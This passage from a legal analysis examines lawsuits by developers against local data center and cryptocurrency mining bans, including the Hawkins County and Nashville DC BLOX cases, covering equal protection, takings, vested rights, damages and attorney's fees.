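The comparison is closer in Hawkins County, in rural northeastern Tennessee. ExoticRidge, a Kentucky company, planned an eight-megawatt bitcoin mine there, a data center whose computers earn cryptocurrency by verifying transactions. The site is beside a plant that separates natural gas liquids and burns off surplus ethane. ExoticRidge intended to buy that ethane and generate its own electricity from it rather than draw power from the grid.

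The county had no zoning, issued no building permits, and called itself a "Constitutional Sanctuary". In 2012 it had adopted the powers in the County Powers Act, a state law that lets counties without zoning regulate nuisances and some land uses, but in 2023 its commissioners resolved never to use the act. ExoticRidge had two generators delivered in May 2025 and applied to the state for an air permit. A newspaper reported the plan on September 10, residents objected, and on September 22 the commissioners voted 10–2 to ban all data centers and cryptocurrency mining.

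The two sides then negotiated a settlement that would have let the mine operate under conditions, but the settlement failed in February 2026 because no commissioner seconded the motion. The Beacon Center, a free-market think tank, sued in federal court on the company's behalf. The complaint, *ExoticRidge Crypto Company LLC v. Hawkins County, Tennessee* (2026), is dated March 31, about three weeks before Eco TIP sued in North Carolina.

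ExoticRidge makes eight claims. Four allege violations of due process and equal protection under the US and Tennessee constitutions. The others rely on state law:

- that the company had a vested right to finish the mine
- that the county totally excluded a lawful business
- that the ban was really a zoning rule, which the county adopted without the required plan, notice and hearing
- that the commissioners left it off their published agenda

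ExoticRidge bases its equal protection claims on a comparison with a glass factory, an explosives plant and a 452-acre silica mine, none of which the county restricts. The county can reply that it left existing businesses alone. In *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court let New Orleans ban pushcart food sellers from the French Quarter while exempting those who had worked there for years.

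Holston Electric Cooperative is a better comparison. According to the complaint, it is also building generators in Bulls Gap. They resemble ExoticRidge's, burn the same ethane and will run continuously, the complaint says. If the county banned the mine because of generator noise, it has to explain why it allows these generators. This is close to the contradiction over which Metro lost *Consolidated Waste*. But the cooperative supplies electricity to local people, and a judge could accept that as a reason to tolerate its noise. The mine's cooling fans would also add noise that the cooperative's generators may not make.

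The claim that the county excluded a lawful business may be stronger. ExoticRidge argues that Tennessee courts presume such a total exclusion invalid, so the county would have to prove that the ban serves public health, safety or welfare. Under rational-basis review, the company carries the burden. Consolidated Waste lost its version of this claim because it had not proved to the court that no suitable site remained in the county. Hawkins County's ban, however, expressly covers the whole county and allows no exceptions.

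### The county's defense and its second ban

The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group helping the county with its defense, says the county has the power to regulate harmful land uses. On June 22 its lawyers advised the commissioners to state more specifically what they had done and why, according to Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit* (2026).

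On July 27 the commissioners passed another resolution banning data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with twelve votes in favor and two members absent. A ruling for ExoticRidge would invalidate the new resolution, according to Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County commissioners pass resolution to ban data centers* (2026), but that probably depends on the ground of the ruling. If the judge held only that the county had failed to announce the 2025 vote, the second ban could survive, provided its vote was properly announced. Both bans would fall if the judge held that the county cannot exclude data centers while permitting comparable industries.

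The second resolution may therefore cure some procedural defects, and it gives the county a chance to record better reasons. It doesn't undo any harm the first ban already caused. ExoticRidge says it has lost about $120,000 a month in expected profits since September 2025. News From The States reported that the suit was still pending in late July, and no ruling has been reported since.

### What officials' remarks can prove

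In emails that the Beacon Center quotes in the complaint, Hawkins County Mayor Mark DeWitte called the county's first ban "totally unconstitutional" and wrote, "We simply cannot outright ban one industry." His opinion, like the Hill County officials' remarks, would not bind a judge.

Remarks about motive have limited value in a claim that compares data centers with other uses. In *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026), Andover's mayor, Tom Walsh, said that no amount of money was worth the divisiveness if a project made so many people scream. A developer could cite this as proof that the township gave in to anger. But the township can defend the ban on grounds of noise or water use whatever Walsh's motive was, as it can in a due process claim. *Cleburne* helps the developer only if the hostility is unrelated to effects that zoning can properly address.

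In a class-of-one claim, officials' remarks can prove that they acted intentionally against a particular company. DeWitte wrote that the County Powers Act was "the only way I could think of to stop the facility", which plainly refers to ExoticRidge. By contrast, Monroe's mayor, Gregory Wolfe, promised to "stop all data centers from coming here", which suggests that he opposed data centers in general rather than Hexa.

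The Sixth Circuit also lets a class-of-one plaintiff prove ill will instead of ruling out every conceivable reason for the decision, as it explained in *Warren v. City of Athens* (2005). But wanting to stop a project does not by itself show ill will toward its owner. Commissioner Robbie Palmer, who drafted the Hawkins County ban, said at the meeting that ExoticRidge had given him no reason to worry. He supported a general ban because the county did not know who else might come. His explanation makes personal ill will harder to prove and gives the county a reason for banning the whole industry.

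Officials' admissions about facts can help an equal protection claim more than their hostility does. Metro's public works director helped the landfill company by testifying that other landfills deserved similar restrictions. Palmer wrote before the vote that there was "zero literature" showing bitcoin mining to be a nuisance, and DeWitte dismissed a warning about dairy cows because there were none nearby. ExoticRidge can use such statements to challenge each of the county's reasons, but it would still have to overcome the concern about noise, which DeWitte himself treated as a possible objection.

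## Takings claims and demands for damages

An equal protection claim fails if the council had any rational reason for its moratorium, but a takings claim can still succeed. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to local governments. Because the rule requires payment but does not forbid the taking, a court can find that a council had the power to adopt a moratorium and a good reason for it, leave it in force, and still order the council to pay.

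The simplest kind of taking is *eminent domain*, in which a government acquires land and pays for it. Nashville's council voted in August to allow this for the DC BLOX site, Nashville Scene reported. A *regulatory taking* is a restriction on land use so severe that the government must pay the owner as if it had taken the property. The owner usually has to sue for that payment by bringing an *inverse condemnation* claim.

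A temporary restriction can also be a taking. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if a restriction amounts to a taking, the government owes compensation for the time the restriction was in force, even if the government later repeals it. RCM Hill cited this rule in *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* to argue that Hill County could not avoid paying by repealing its moratorium. But the church in *First English* never received compensation, because a California court later decided that halting construction on its flood-prone campsite was not a taking.

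K&L Gates thinks takings claims may attract the most attention because developers anywhere in the country could use them to seek compensation for bans. But these claims are hard to reconcile with the argument that a moratorium is void. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that the Takings Clause presupposes a valid public purpose and that compensation cannot cure an otherwise impermissible act. RCM Hill argued both that Hill County had taken its property and that the county had no power to adopt the moratorium. A plaintiff may make these arguments in the alternative, but the more it stresses that the moratorium is void, the more a judge may see the case as one about illegality rather than compensation.

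### Lucas, Penn Central and Tahoe-Sierra

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later a new state law barred him from building houses there. A state court found that the ban had made the lots worthless.

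A data center moratorium rarely removes every valuable use of land, because the owner can still farm it, sell it or build a warehouse on it. RCM Hill argued that the moratorium it challenged did so, because only a data center could justify the roughly $100,000 an acre it had agreed to pay. But the test under *Lucas* is whether any valuable use remains, not whether that use justifies the price a buyer agreed to pay. The county appraisal district valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre, and at that rate 800 acres would still be worth about $5.7 million.

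Most owners therefore have to rely on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above the station, and the city refused under its landmarks law. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the station. It directed courts to weigh three factors:

- the economic impact of the restriction on the owner
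- how far it interferes with the owner's "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- the character of the government's action

Courts apply these factors to the whole parcel, not just the part or the use that the government has restricted.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court applied the same idea to time. The agency had halted most development on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The owners argued that *Lucas* entitled them to payment because they had lost all use of their land during those months. The Court disagreed, because the land would recover its value when the halt ended. It held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking and that *Penn Central* is the better test. The owners had not pursued a *Penn Central* claim on appeal, so the Court did not decide whether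 32 months was too long under that test.

The opinion suggests that moratoriums lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". Shadowbox quotes this remark twice in a letter attached to its appeal of the planning department's decision, which it filed on DeKalb County's *Zoning Board of Appeals (ZBA) Application* (2026). DeKalb's moratorium has already lasted more than a year. But the Court said only that this "may well be true", and the owners lost that case, which concerned a much longer halt.

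### A one-year moratorium in numbers

Suppose a company pays $20 million for industrial land where the zoning code allows data centers by right. The county then stops accepting data center applications for one year. A warehouse builder would pay $12 million for the site. Interest, taxes and insurance cost the company $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million over the year.

A buyer who expected the moratorium to end on time might pay $18 million for the company's land, which puts the loss at 10 percent. The company would claim a loss of $8 million, or 40 percent, but that would be the loss from a permanent ban. It can't simply add its holding costs to the 10 percent loss, because the buyer's lower offer already reflects the cost of waiting. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which it had upheld laws that reduced land values by 75 and 87.5 percent.

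The second factor favors the company if data centers were allowed by right when it bought the land, especially if planning staff had confirmed this in writing. It favors the county if commissioners were already debating a moratorium by then. On the third factor, the county would point out that the moratorium applies to every data center developer and gives officials time to write rules. The company would need evidence that officials were not writing rules or wanted to stop one project.

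On these numbers, a court would probably find no taking. The company would have a better case if the county kept extending the moratorium without drafting any rules. After four years, the holding costs would reach $7.2 million, and buyers might offer little more than the warehouse price.

Even if the company won, it would not receive the $20 million it paid, because it would still own the land. Courts often measure a temporary taking by the fair rent for the period. If a year's rent were 6 percent of the purchase price, the company could claim $1.2 million, less the value of any use it could still make of the site.

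### SW Nashville and ripeness

Ripeness, the requirement of a final decision, matters especially in takings cases, because a court cannot tell whether a restriction goes too far until it knows what the government will allow on the land. Owners also once had to seek compensation in state court before suing in federal court, but the Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019).

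*SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville*, a Sixth Circuit case about apartments, shows that a refusal to process an application can be a final decision. The court ruled on August 14, 2026, three days after DC BLOX sued the same government.

SW Nashville bought a derelict building in Nashville's East Bank district in 2022. The zoning code allowed apartments there by right, and in June the company applied for final site plan approval. The planning commission responded with an indefinite hold on the property because the Metro government might need some of the land for a road. Metro told the company by email that it "must defer review of building permits" until it had assessed possible routes. A meeting with Metro's chief development officer in the fall of 2023 changed nothing, and the company sued in May 2024.

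SW Nashville put its holding costs at about $200,000 a month, excluding property taxes. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group that represents the company, says the hold has left it with more than $8.2 million in taxes and maintenance fees.

Judge Aleta Trauger dismissed the takings and due process claims as unripe, although Metro had not asked for dismissal on that ground. She found that Metro had made no final decision, because it had neither granted nor denied the application. She also found the delay reasonable.

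The Sixth Circuit reversed. The company was already losing money, so its claims did not depend on events that might never happen. The Supreme Court had called finality a "relatively modest" requirement in *Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021), where it said an owner need only show that the government has committed itself to a position. Metro had done so by blocking all construction on the site, a hold the judges described as "a property-use decision made, not a decision delayed". Metro also acknowledged that the company could do nothing more to resolve the matter except go to court.

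The court applied the same ripeness test to the due process claims because they arose from the same loss of property rights. It did not decide whether Metro had violated either constitutional guarantee. When the case returns to the trial court, Metro can still argue that the company sued too late. The company may also have to show that the delay was "extraordinary," which the Sixth Circuit requires for government delay to count as a taking.

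Like the Nashville hold, a moratorium with a fixed end date makes the government's position clear while it lasts. If a county refuses to review any data center application until March, a developer that has lost money from the delay need not wait to see what happens afterward. This should help developers seeking compensation for time already lost.

But the ruling does not settle the question, because Metro's hold was indefinite and stopped all construction, while a data center moratorium expires and leaves other uses available. The judges also noted SW Nashville's allegation that "anticipated Code changes" were not the reason Metro was holding up the application. Most data center moratoriums exist to give officials time to change the code, so a local government can argue that it has not yet made its final decision.

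A developer may need to request an exemption from a moratorium before a judge will treat the restriction as final. The Sixth Circuit has similarly held that a zoning decision may not be final until the owner has sought and failed to obtain a variance, which is permission to depart from a zoning rule. Wixom's council refused Wixom Industrial One an exemption, so that developer has stronger evidence of a final decision. RCM Hill argued that it did not need to request a waiver because Hill County's moratorium was void and its waiver standards were too vague. Abbott Land Holdings requested an exemption for a 270-acre project, according to The Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026), but county commissioners repealed the moratorium before considering the request.

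*SW Nashville* binds the federal judges hearing the suits against Gibraltar, Hawkins County and Urbana. Judges in Georgia, Texas and New Jersey may follow its reasoning but don't have to. A moratorium's fixed end date is likely to hinder most developers more in proving a taking than in getting a court to hear the claim.

### An expired moratorium in Clarksville

A Tennessee case shows that a takings claim can continue after a short moratorium ends. Durrett Investment Company owned 228 acres in Clarksville zoned for housing. In December 2010, the city halted development for eight months in a 250-foot-wide corridor where it might build a road. The company alleged that the moratorium covered a significant portion of its land and stopped the whole project. It also said that the city had no funding or final route for the road and did not expect to build it for at least 11 years.

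In *Durrett Investment Company, LP v. The City of Clarksville, TN* (2013), the Court of Appeals of Tennessee revived a company's takings claim over a moratorium. The trial judge had dismissed the claim, noting that the moratorium had a valid purpose, had expired, and had covered only part of the property. The appeals court held that the company had alleged enough facts for a judge to apply the *Penn Central* factors, but it expressed no opinion on whether the moratorium was a taking.

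Nashville's moratorium lasted 133 days, so *Durrett* would help a developer rebut the argument that a halt of a few months can never be a taking. But Tennessee's state courts dismiss a complaint only if no set of facts could support the claim, while federal courts require the complaint to state a plausible claim, so a developer in federal court needs more detail about its losses than Durrett supplied. Clarksville, like Nashville in the East Bank, was also keeping land clear that it might later have to buy for a road. A council that pauses applications to write noise rules is not trying to acquire the land, and a judge may find that kind of pause more defensible.

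### The sums demanded

The damages amount in a complaint is the developer's own figure, and a court does not test it until the developer has shown it has a valid claim. RCM Hill warned in its complaint of liability above $100 million but left the amount of compensation to the judge or jury.

| Local government | Sum demanded | What it is said to measure | Spending the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
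| Hill County, Texas | More than $100 million | "Liabilities and damages", with no calculation | Nearly $1 million |
| Monroe Township, New Jersey | More than $300 million on each count | Loss of the site's use as a data center | Unconfirmed |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | $30 million | Unconfirmed | About $36.7 million since July 2024 |

RCM Hill demanded more than 100 times what it had spent. In its complaint, the company emphasized the $80 million price of the land and a $61.75 million deposit for grid capacity, but it had not yet paid either sum. It mainly feared losing its place in the grid operator's Batch Zero study, but the county repealed the moratorium more than a month before the company's next deadline. RCM Hill also said that lenders and potential tenants had lost interest, which a repeal might not reverse.

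By a rough calculation, an award for the 23-day moratorium might have been much smaller. Even if RCM Hill had already paid $80 million for the land, an 8 percent annual return on that money would come to about $400,000 for 23 days. The company could have sought more for harm that outlasted the moratorium, but it would have had to prove that the moratorium caused that harm. Compensation for a taking also generally excludes profits an owner hoped to earn from a future business.

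In Monroe, Hexa seeks more than $300 million on each of its twenty counts, according to McKillop. A plaintiff can recover only once for the same loss, so these demands do not add up to $6 billion. McKillop lists no takings claim among the counts, so Hexa would have to win damages on another ground. If Hexa can still build the two warehouses that the planning board approved, its loss is at most the difference between the site's value with a data center and its value with the warehouses.

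Shadowbox is demanding less than it says it spent after dropping its plans for a film studio. In its appeal filed with DeKalb County, the company says it spent about $14.7 million of that amount after the county's formal zoning letter of February 2025, which could help it show investment-backed expectations under *Penn Central*. The company also says that county commissioners rejected draft data center rules on June 23 and had not funded the study they cited as a reason for extending the moratorium. If so, DeKalb will find it harder to justify the long delay.

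But Shadowbox bought the land in 2021 for the studio, which it says market conditions later made infeasible. DeKalb can argue that it did not cause that loss, that the industrial zoning allows other uses, and that some of the company's spending on the site would benefit any future project. The $30 million figure may be an estimate of spending the company cannot recover.

### How local governments respond

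Monroe calls Hexa's case an ordinary land-use dispute and argues that a change of policy after public opposition does not violate the Constitution. In DeKalb, supervising county attorney John Jones told Shadowbox's lawyer in June that he remained "unpersuaded" that the company had a viable vested rights claim. Jones was responding to the state-law claim, but the issue also matters for compensation, because a company with no right to build a data center will struggle to show that the county took anything as valuable as that right.

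Local governments can also repeat their argument that early spending is an ordinary business risk that taxpayers should not have to cover. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court warned that requiring payment for every delay would make regulation "a luxury few governments could afford" and might lead officials to rush their decisions to avoid the cost.

But under the *Penn Central* factors, a court can distinguish a company that spent money after receiving official assurances from one that simply speculated on land. This is another reason Shadowbox's takings claim looks stronger than RCM Hill's.

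### Legal fees as leverage

A developer that wins a Section 1983 case can usually recover its legal fees under a related statute, Section 1988, while a winning defendant can normally do so only if the suit was frivolous. A small county may therefore have good reason to settle even if it expects to defeat a $100 million claim.

An award of attorney's fees can exceed the damages. In *City of Riverside v. Rivera* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld about $245,000 in fees for plaintiffs who had won $33,350 in damages. But in *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992), the Court held that a plaintiff who sought $17 million and won one dollar should receive no fees. A developer whose victory is mainly symbolic may therefore have to pay its own lawyers.

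A local government can reduce the risk of owing attorney's fees by repealing its moratorium early. Under *Buckhannon Board & Care Home v. West Virginia* (2001), a plaintiff does not qualify for fees merely because its lawsuit prompted the defendant to change its conduct. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction is not enough either if the case becomes moot before a final ruling.

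RCM Hill had not yet won an award of legal fees when Hill County repealed its moratorium. County Attorney David Holmes said on June 9 that officials had hoped the repeal would bring a quick dismissal, according to Lakelander. But the claim for past damages remained, so RCM Hill could still win and recover its fees. The county eventually paid $100,000 toward those fees. County Judge Shane Brassell told KXXV that the money came from a contingency fund and did not require cuts to services.

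A government that expects to lose only a small sum can also make a formal offer of judgment under the federal court rules. If the developer rejects the offer and then wins no more than the government offered, it cannot recover the legal fees it incurs after the offer, as the Supreme Court held in *Marek v. Chesny* (1985).

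## The Nashville case from complaint to dismissal

Hill County repealed its moratorium and settled, but Nashville kept its measures in place, and DC BLOX lost the first ruling in its federal lawsuit. The company combined a vested rights argument under Tennessee law with constitutional claims, most of which depend on whether it had a right to build before the Metro Council acted on July 21, 2026. Such a right would mean that the city held up a lawful project, rather than changing the rules for one that the law did not yet protect.

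### The site and the petition

The site is a 23.49-acre office property in Grassmere Park, next to the Nashville Zoo. DC BLOX bought it for $23 million in July. Asurion, a technology and insurance company, used to lease the property and, according to the complaint, ran offices and a data center there.

The project is small compared with those in the other lawsuits. DC BLOX publicly proposed a single-story, 69,200-square-foot building with 10 megawatts of capacity, according to *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo* (Bavto, 2026). The Gibraltar project would draw ten times as much power. Other accounts describe a larger project in Nashville. Techstrong IT reported plans for two data centers, and WPLN put the cost at more than $700 million.

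The zoo has about 3,700 animals, according to *Data Center Turned Away From Site Near Nashville Zoo* (Schiavo, 2026), and it worried that noise from the data center would upset or harm some of them. More than half a million people signed a petition against the project. The Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center* pointed out that at least two dozen data centers, some of them far bigger, already operate in Middle Tennessee. Fisk University's plan had attracted some opposition in May, but the zoo's appeal turned data centers into a citywide issue.

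DC BLOX bought the land late in the dispute. Axios' *DC Blox closes on property near Nashville zoo* (2026) reported the purchase on July 17, when the moratorium and the new zoning rules were both due for a final vote the following week. The company therefore knew about the proposed rules when it paid for the land, which weakens any claim that it bought in reliance on the old ones. However, it had been discussing the project with zoning staff since March and may already have been committed to the purchase.

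### What Metro did to stop the project

On July 21 the Metro Council adopted the permit moratorium and the new zoning rules at the same meeting.

The zoning rules were the bigger obstacle because they had no end date. They bar data centers of more than 500,000 square feet and steer smaller ones toward heavy industrial areas, where a developer needs a special exception and a public hearing, according to BTW Media. New facilities must also be at least half a mile from homes, schools, parks and other sensitive places. DC BLOX's proposed building is about a seventh of the maximum size, so its problem is the location. The half-mile rule may not apply to the project, since Focal News describes it as a rule for large data centers and Axios expected the project to count as midsized. However, Focal News also reported that the new rules do not permit any data center on the site.

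While the bills were advancing, WPLN reported that it was unclear whether any of them could halt the DC BLOX project. Axios raised the same doubt because the company's plans predated the legislation.

Eminent domain would avoid that problem because Metro can buy land regardless of what its owner is entitled to build there. The council approved Mayor Freddie O'Connell's proposal 27 to 5 early on August 5, in a meeting that began the day before, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). The measure lets Metro negotiate for the site and condemn it if the two sides cannot agree. Bavto expected a long and expensive process that might include a lawsuit over whether the acquisition served a public purpose.

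Tennessee narrowed its definition of public use in 2006 and generally excludes acquisitions for private benefit. Metro could more easily defend taking the land for a use such as a park than taking it only to keep a data center out. It would also have to pay market value, which depends partly on what a buyer could lawfully build there. A vested right to build a data center would probably make the site more expensive, so Metro has a financial reason to contest that right even if it plans to buy. By early December, Metro had not acquired the land.

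### The complaint

DC BLOX sued in federal court in Nashville on August 11, a week after the council meeting on eminent domain. The complaint makes nine claims, according to Byrom's report. The full list is unconfirmed, but the main arguments are known from accounts of the complaint.

The company first argued that its project had vested under Tennessee law because the zoning allowed a data center when it applied for permits. Its best evidence was a ruling by the city's own zoning administrator that the use was acceptable under the old zoning.

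DC BLOX also mentioned Asurion's earlier data center, which helps show that the use was not new to the site. Tennessee law separately protects an existing business use when the zoning changes, but an owner generally loses that protection after 30 continuous months without the use. Asurion has since moved to another Nashville office, and Nashville Scene reported that it was unclear what kind of data storage it had done at Grassmere. A server room that supported an insurance company's offices would be a weak precedent for a commercial data center.

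The equal protection claim alleged that Metro had singled out DC BLOX. The complaint calls the moratorium a "targeted attack" and says the council used "every tool" and "every avenue" to deny or delay the project. It cites public statements by O'Connell and by Courtney Johnston, the council member who represents the area and sponsored the moratorium. It also describes a June 12 phone call in which Wally Dietz, then Metro's legal director, allegedly said Metro would do whatever it could to make sure the project was not built.

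If Dietz said this, it is stronger evidence of intent than most of the remarks in the other lawsuits. Dietz was talking about one company's project, almost six weeks before the council voted, whereas Monroe Township's mayor promised to stop all data centers. But intent alone would not win the claim. The zoo next door gives Metro an obvious reason to treat the project differently, and the moratorium applied to every data center developer in the city.

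DC BLOX's more useful allegation is that Metro kept processing another data center application that was pending when the moratorium began. Metro meanwhile put DC BLOX's demolition, grading and building permits on hold. A class-of-one claim needs a close comparison, and two applications pending on the same day are at least close in time. The other project's identity is unconfirmed. If it already had an approval that vested its rights, or was far from homes and other sensitive places, Metro could easily explain the difference in treatment.

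Nashville Scene reported that the complaint alleged violations of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The reference to the Fifth suggests a takings claim, which would be difficult because the moratorium lasted 133 days, the site already had usable office buildings, and the company bought it only days before a final vote on the new rules.

DC BLOX asked the judge to declare the moratorium and the zoning rules unlawful, stop Metro from enforcing them and order Metro to resume processing the company's permits. It also sought damages. According to Axios, the company had offered to divide the property, building on one part and letting the zoo acquire the rest.

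### When a right vests in Tennessee

The Tennessee Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 was meant to give developers an earlier and clearer date than the courts had. The courts' older test, which Pratt failed in Chattanooga, required substantial construction or related liabilities. The act protects a project once the local government *approves* one of three things:

- a preliminary development plan
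- a final development plan, if local rules do not require a preliminary one
- a building permit, if the building did not need an approved preliminary plan

The development standards in force on the approval date then continue to apply to the project. For a development plan, this protection initially lasts three years. In that time, the developer must obtain final approval and any necessary permits, and begin preparing the site. The protection can last longer if the work goes ahead. A building permit protects the project while the permit is valid.

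The act also pauses the protection period during a local moratorium, so a developer with an approved plan does not lose time. A local government can override a vested right in limited circumstances, for example if it determines in writing that the project seriously threatens public health, safety or welfare and that the developer cannot remove the threat within a reasonable time under the old standards.

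Under the act as enacted in 2014, filing an application does not by itself protect a project. Suppose a developer applies for a building permit on July 10, and the council changes the zoning on July 21, before the city has issued the permit. The developer has no statutory vested right at that point. If the city had issued the permit on July 20, the developer would have one, even without having started construction.

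DC BLOX could argue that Metro had given it an approval before July 21, because the zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, had classified the project as an office after what he described as conceptual discussions in March. But a classification is an interpretation of the zoning code, not a development plan, which describes what the owner will build and where. Eco TIP had a similar problem with its zoning letter in North Carolina, though it could also point to several years of permitted site work. Tennessee's act has no equivalent of Georgia's rule protecting owners who spend money because of officials' assurances.

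A second doctrine, the *pending ordinance doctrine*, could hurt the company. Tennessee courts recognize that a city may sometimes refuse a permit for a project that a pending zoning ordinance would forbid. The state's Supreme Court considered the doctrine in *Harding Academy v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2007), a dispute over demolition permits. Hargis received DC BLOX's construction floor plans on July 17, days before the council's final vote. An application complete in March would have been in a better position than one completed that week.

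### Metro's position

Metro's formal answer to the complaint is unconfirmed. Axios reported that Metro officials signaled in August that they did not consider the property vested. If they were right, Metro could answer most of the case by arguing that DC BLOX owned the land and had applied for permits but was not entitled to them.

Metro could defend the moratorium itself on ordinary planning grounds. Nashville had no zoning category for data centers before July, and the council was writing limits on noise, generators and location. Writing such rules is a legitimate purpose under rational-basis review, whatever individual officials thought of DC BLOX.

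Metro's own zoning administrator, Hargis, had weakened this defense by telling the company that its use fit the zoning. After the federal judge ruled, he put that view in writing to the zoning board.

### The October ruling

The judge dismissed the suit in early October and denied the preliminary injunction. The judge's name is unconfirmed. Akers called the opinion "scathing" and said the judge found no legal backing for the company's claims.

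Law360 noted that DC BLOX described its property interest inconsistently, which was part of the problem. Byrom similarly reported that the company had not said clearly enough which rights Metro took away.

This defect is serious because different property interests support different claims. Ownership of the land can support a takings claim, a vested right would entitle DC BLOX to the old zoning rules, and an entitlement to a permit could support a due process claim. A judge cannot tell whether Metro took something away without knowing which interest the company claims.

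Press accounts of the complaint appear inconsistent about whether DC BLOX already had its permits. Nashville Banner reported that the company accused the city of changing the rules after the company had "secured the necessary permits". Yet DC BLOX also asked for an order making Metro resume processing its demolition, grading and building permits, which it would not need if it already held them. It is unconfirmed whether the judge relied on this point. The permits' status matters because, under Tennessee's act, a building permit can create a vested right only once it has been issued.

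An equal protection claim does not require a property interest, so the judge would have needed another reason to dismiss it, such as that the developer's project was not similar enough to the one Metro kept processing. It is unconfirmed whether the judge dismissed this claim and, if so, why.

### How much of the suit the judge dismissed

Law360 reported that the judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, while Akers wrote that the court had "largely dismissed" it. Byrom wrote that the judge dismissed three of the nine claims and gave DC BLOX 21 days to file a clearer version of them.

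The judge most likely dismissed all or nearly all of the nine claims and invited DC BLOX to rewrite three of them. Taken literally, Byrom's sentence would leave six claims in place, which is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts or with Byrom's own headline, which says the judge threw the lawsuit out.

On that reading, what happened to the other six claims can't be confirmed without the text of the order. The judge may have left some state-law claims to the Tennessee courts, as federal judges often do when they dismiss the federal claims early. Some of the nine may also have been requests for a declaration or an injunction, which are remedies but which lawyers sometimes list as separate claims. "Largely" could also mean that a claim survived.

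The judge's refusal of an injunction is easier to understand, because a company whose complaint does not state a valid claim cannot show that it is likely to win. DC BLOX's request for damages also weakened any argument that its harm was irreparable. By early October the moratorium had about eight weeks left, and suspending it would not have allowed construction unless the judge also suspended the zoning rules.

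If the judge ruled on October 7, the day the first reports appeared, the 21 days ended on October 28. Whether DC BLOX filed an amended complaint by then is unconfirmed, but Focal News reported that a federal judge would hear arguments on December 1 in the company's "appeal" of the dismissal. This was probably not a formal appeal. A three-judge Sixth Circuit panel would hear an appeal, usually many months after the ruling, and a plaintiff normally cannot appeal while it can still amend its complaint. A hearing before one judge fits better with a request to reconsider the dismissal or a dispute over an amended complaint, but the hearing's purpose and result are unconfirmed.

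The federal case had another deadline on Monday, December 7, according to Focal News' *DC BLOX Faces Federal Court Deadline as Nashville's Eminent Domain Threat Looms* (2026). DC BLOX therefore still had a case in the trial court on December 6.

### The zoning administrator's letter

While the federal case continued, Johnston and the zoo challenged the project before Metro's Board of Zoning Appeals. They disputed how the data center was classified and which rules applied to it, according to Focal News' *Nashville Zoo Data Center Fight Heads to Zoning Appeals Hearing* (2026).

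Hargis explained his decisions in a November 10 letter to the board, which Focal News reported on December 1. He had changed the classification from office to warehouse after receiving the floor plans on July 17. The plans showed a building he described as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers", with some small offices. The site's zoning allowed both uses.

Hargis then told the board that Metro could not apply the new data center rules to this application. In his view, Tennessee law required officials to review a permit application under the rules in force when the applicant filed it. He added that he would have classified the project as a data center if the new rules had existed then.

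The letter was awkward for Metro because the city had argued that nothing protected the project, and its own official now said that the old rules did. But the letter could not create a vested right, because it gave Hargis's view of state law, which the board had the power to reject.

Johnston objected that Hargis's approach would let developers secure old zoning with incomplete applications. She said a company could draw "a snowman on a piece of paper", call it a site plan and claim to have vested. Her example is exaggerated, but the problem is a real one for rules based on the filing date. Washington State avoids it by protecting only complete applications. It is unconfirmed whether DC BLOX's application was complete on July 21.

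### Why the board ruled against DC BLOX

The board heard both appeals on December 3 and ruled unanimously that DC BLOX had no vested right, according to Focal News' *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). The new rules therefore applied.

The lawyers disagreed about which event determines the rules that apply to a project. Doug Sloan, representing DC BLOX, told the board, "You vest at the time of the application." He said the company was asking the board only to recognize that it had vested in the zoning, not to grant a building permit. Bill Herbert, the zoo's lawyer, replied that "building permits vest upon issuance."

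Herbert's position matches the 2014 act, which refers to approval. Sloan was trying to separate the zoning from the permit so that the company could keep the old list of permitted uses even though Metro had not approved its building. That required a rule outside the act's list of approvals. Hargis evidently thought state law contained one, but which provision he had in mind is unconfirmed. Judging by its decision, the board either found no such rule or found that DC BLOX had not met its conditions.

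The board also discussed whether Hargis should have classified the data center as a warehouse. This made little difference once the board had decided that the new rules applied, because those rules have a category for data centers and Hargis agreed that the project belonged in it. If a court later decided that DC BLOX had vested under the old code, the company would have to defend the warehouse label, and opponents could argue that a data center runs computers rather than just storing them.

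DC BLOX can challenge the board's decision in court, Elliott reported in *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*. In Tennessee, an owner normally has 60 days to ask a state court to review such a decision, so the company would have until about the beginning of February 2027. The court would generally defer to the board on the facts but decide for itself what the vesting statute means. On that question, DC BLOX could cite Hargis's letter and would, unusually, be defending a Metro official's reading of the law against a Metro board. Its lawyer said after the hearing that the company was evaluating its next steps.

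The decision also weakens the federal case. Under *University of Tennessee v. Elliott* (1986), a federal court hearing a Section 1983 claim must accept the factual findings of a state or local body that acted like a court, if the state's own courts would do so and the parties had a fair chance to present their case. A finding that Metro had issued no permit before July 21, for example, could be hard to challenge. The judge would be freer to disagree with the board about Tennessee law, but would have little reason to recognize a property interest that the board had just rejected and a state court might soon consider.

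### What the moratorium's expiry left to decide

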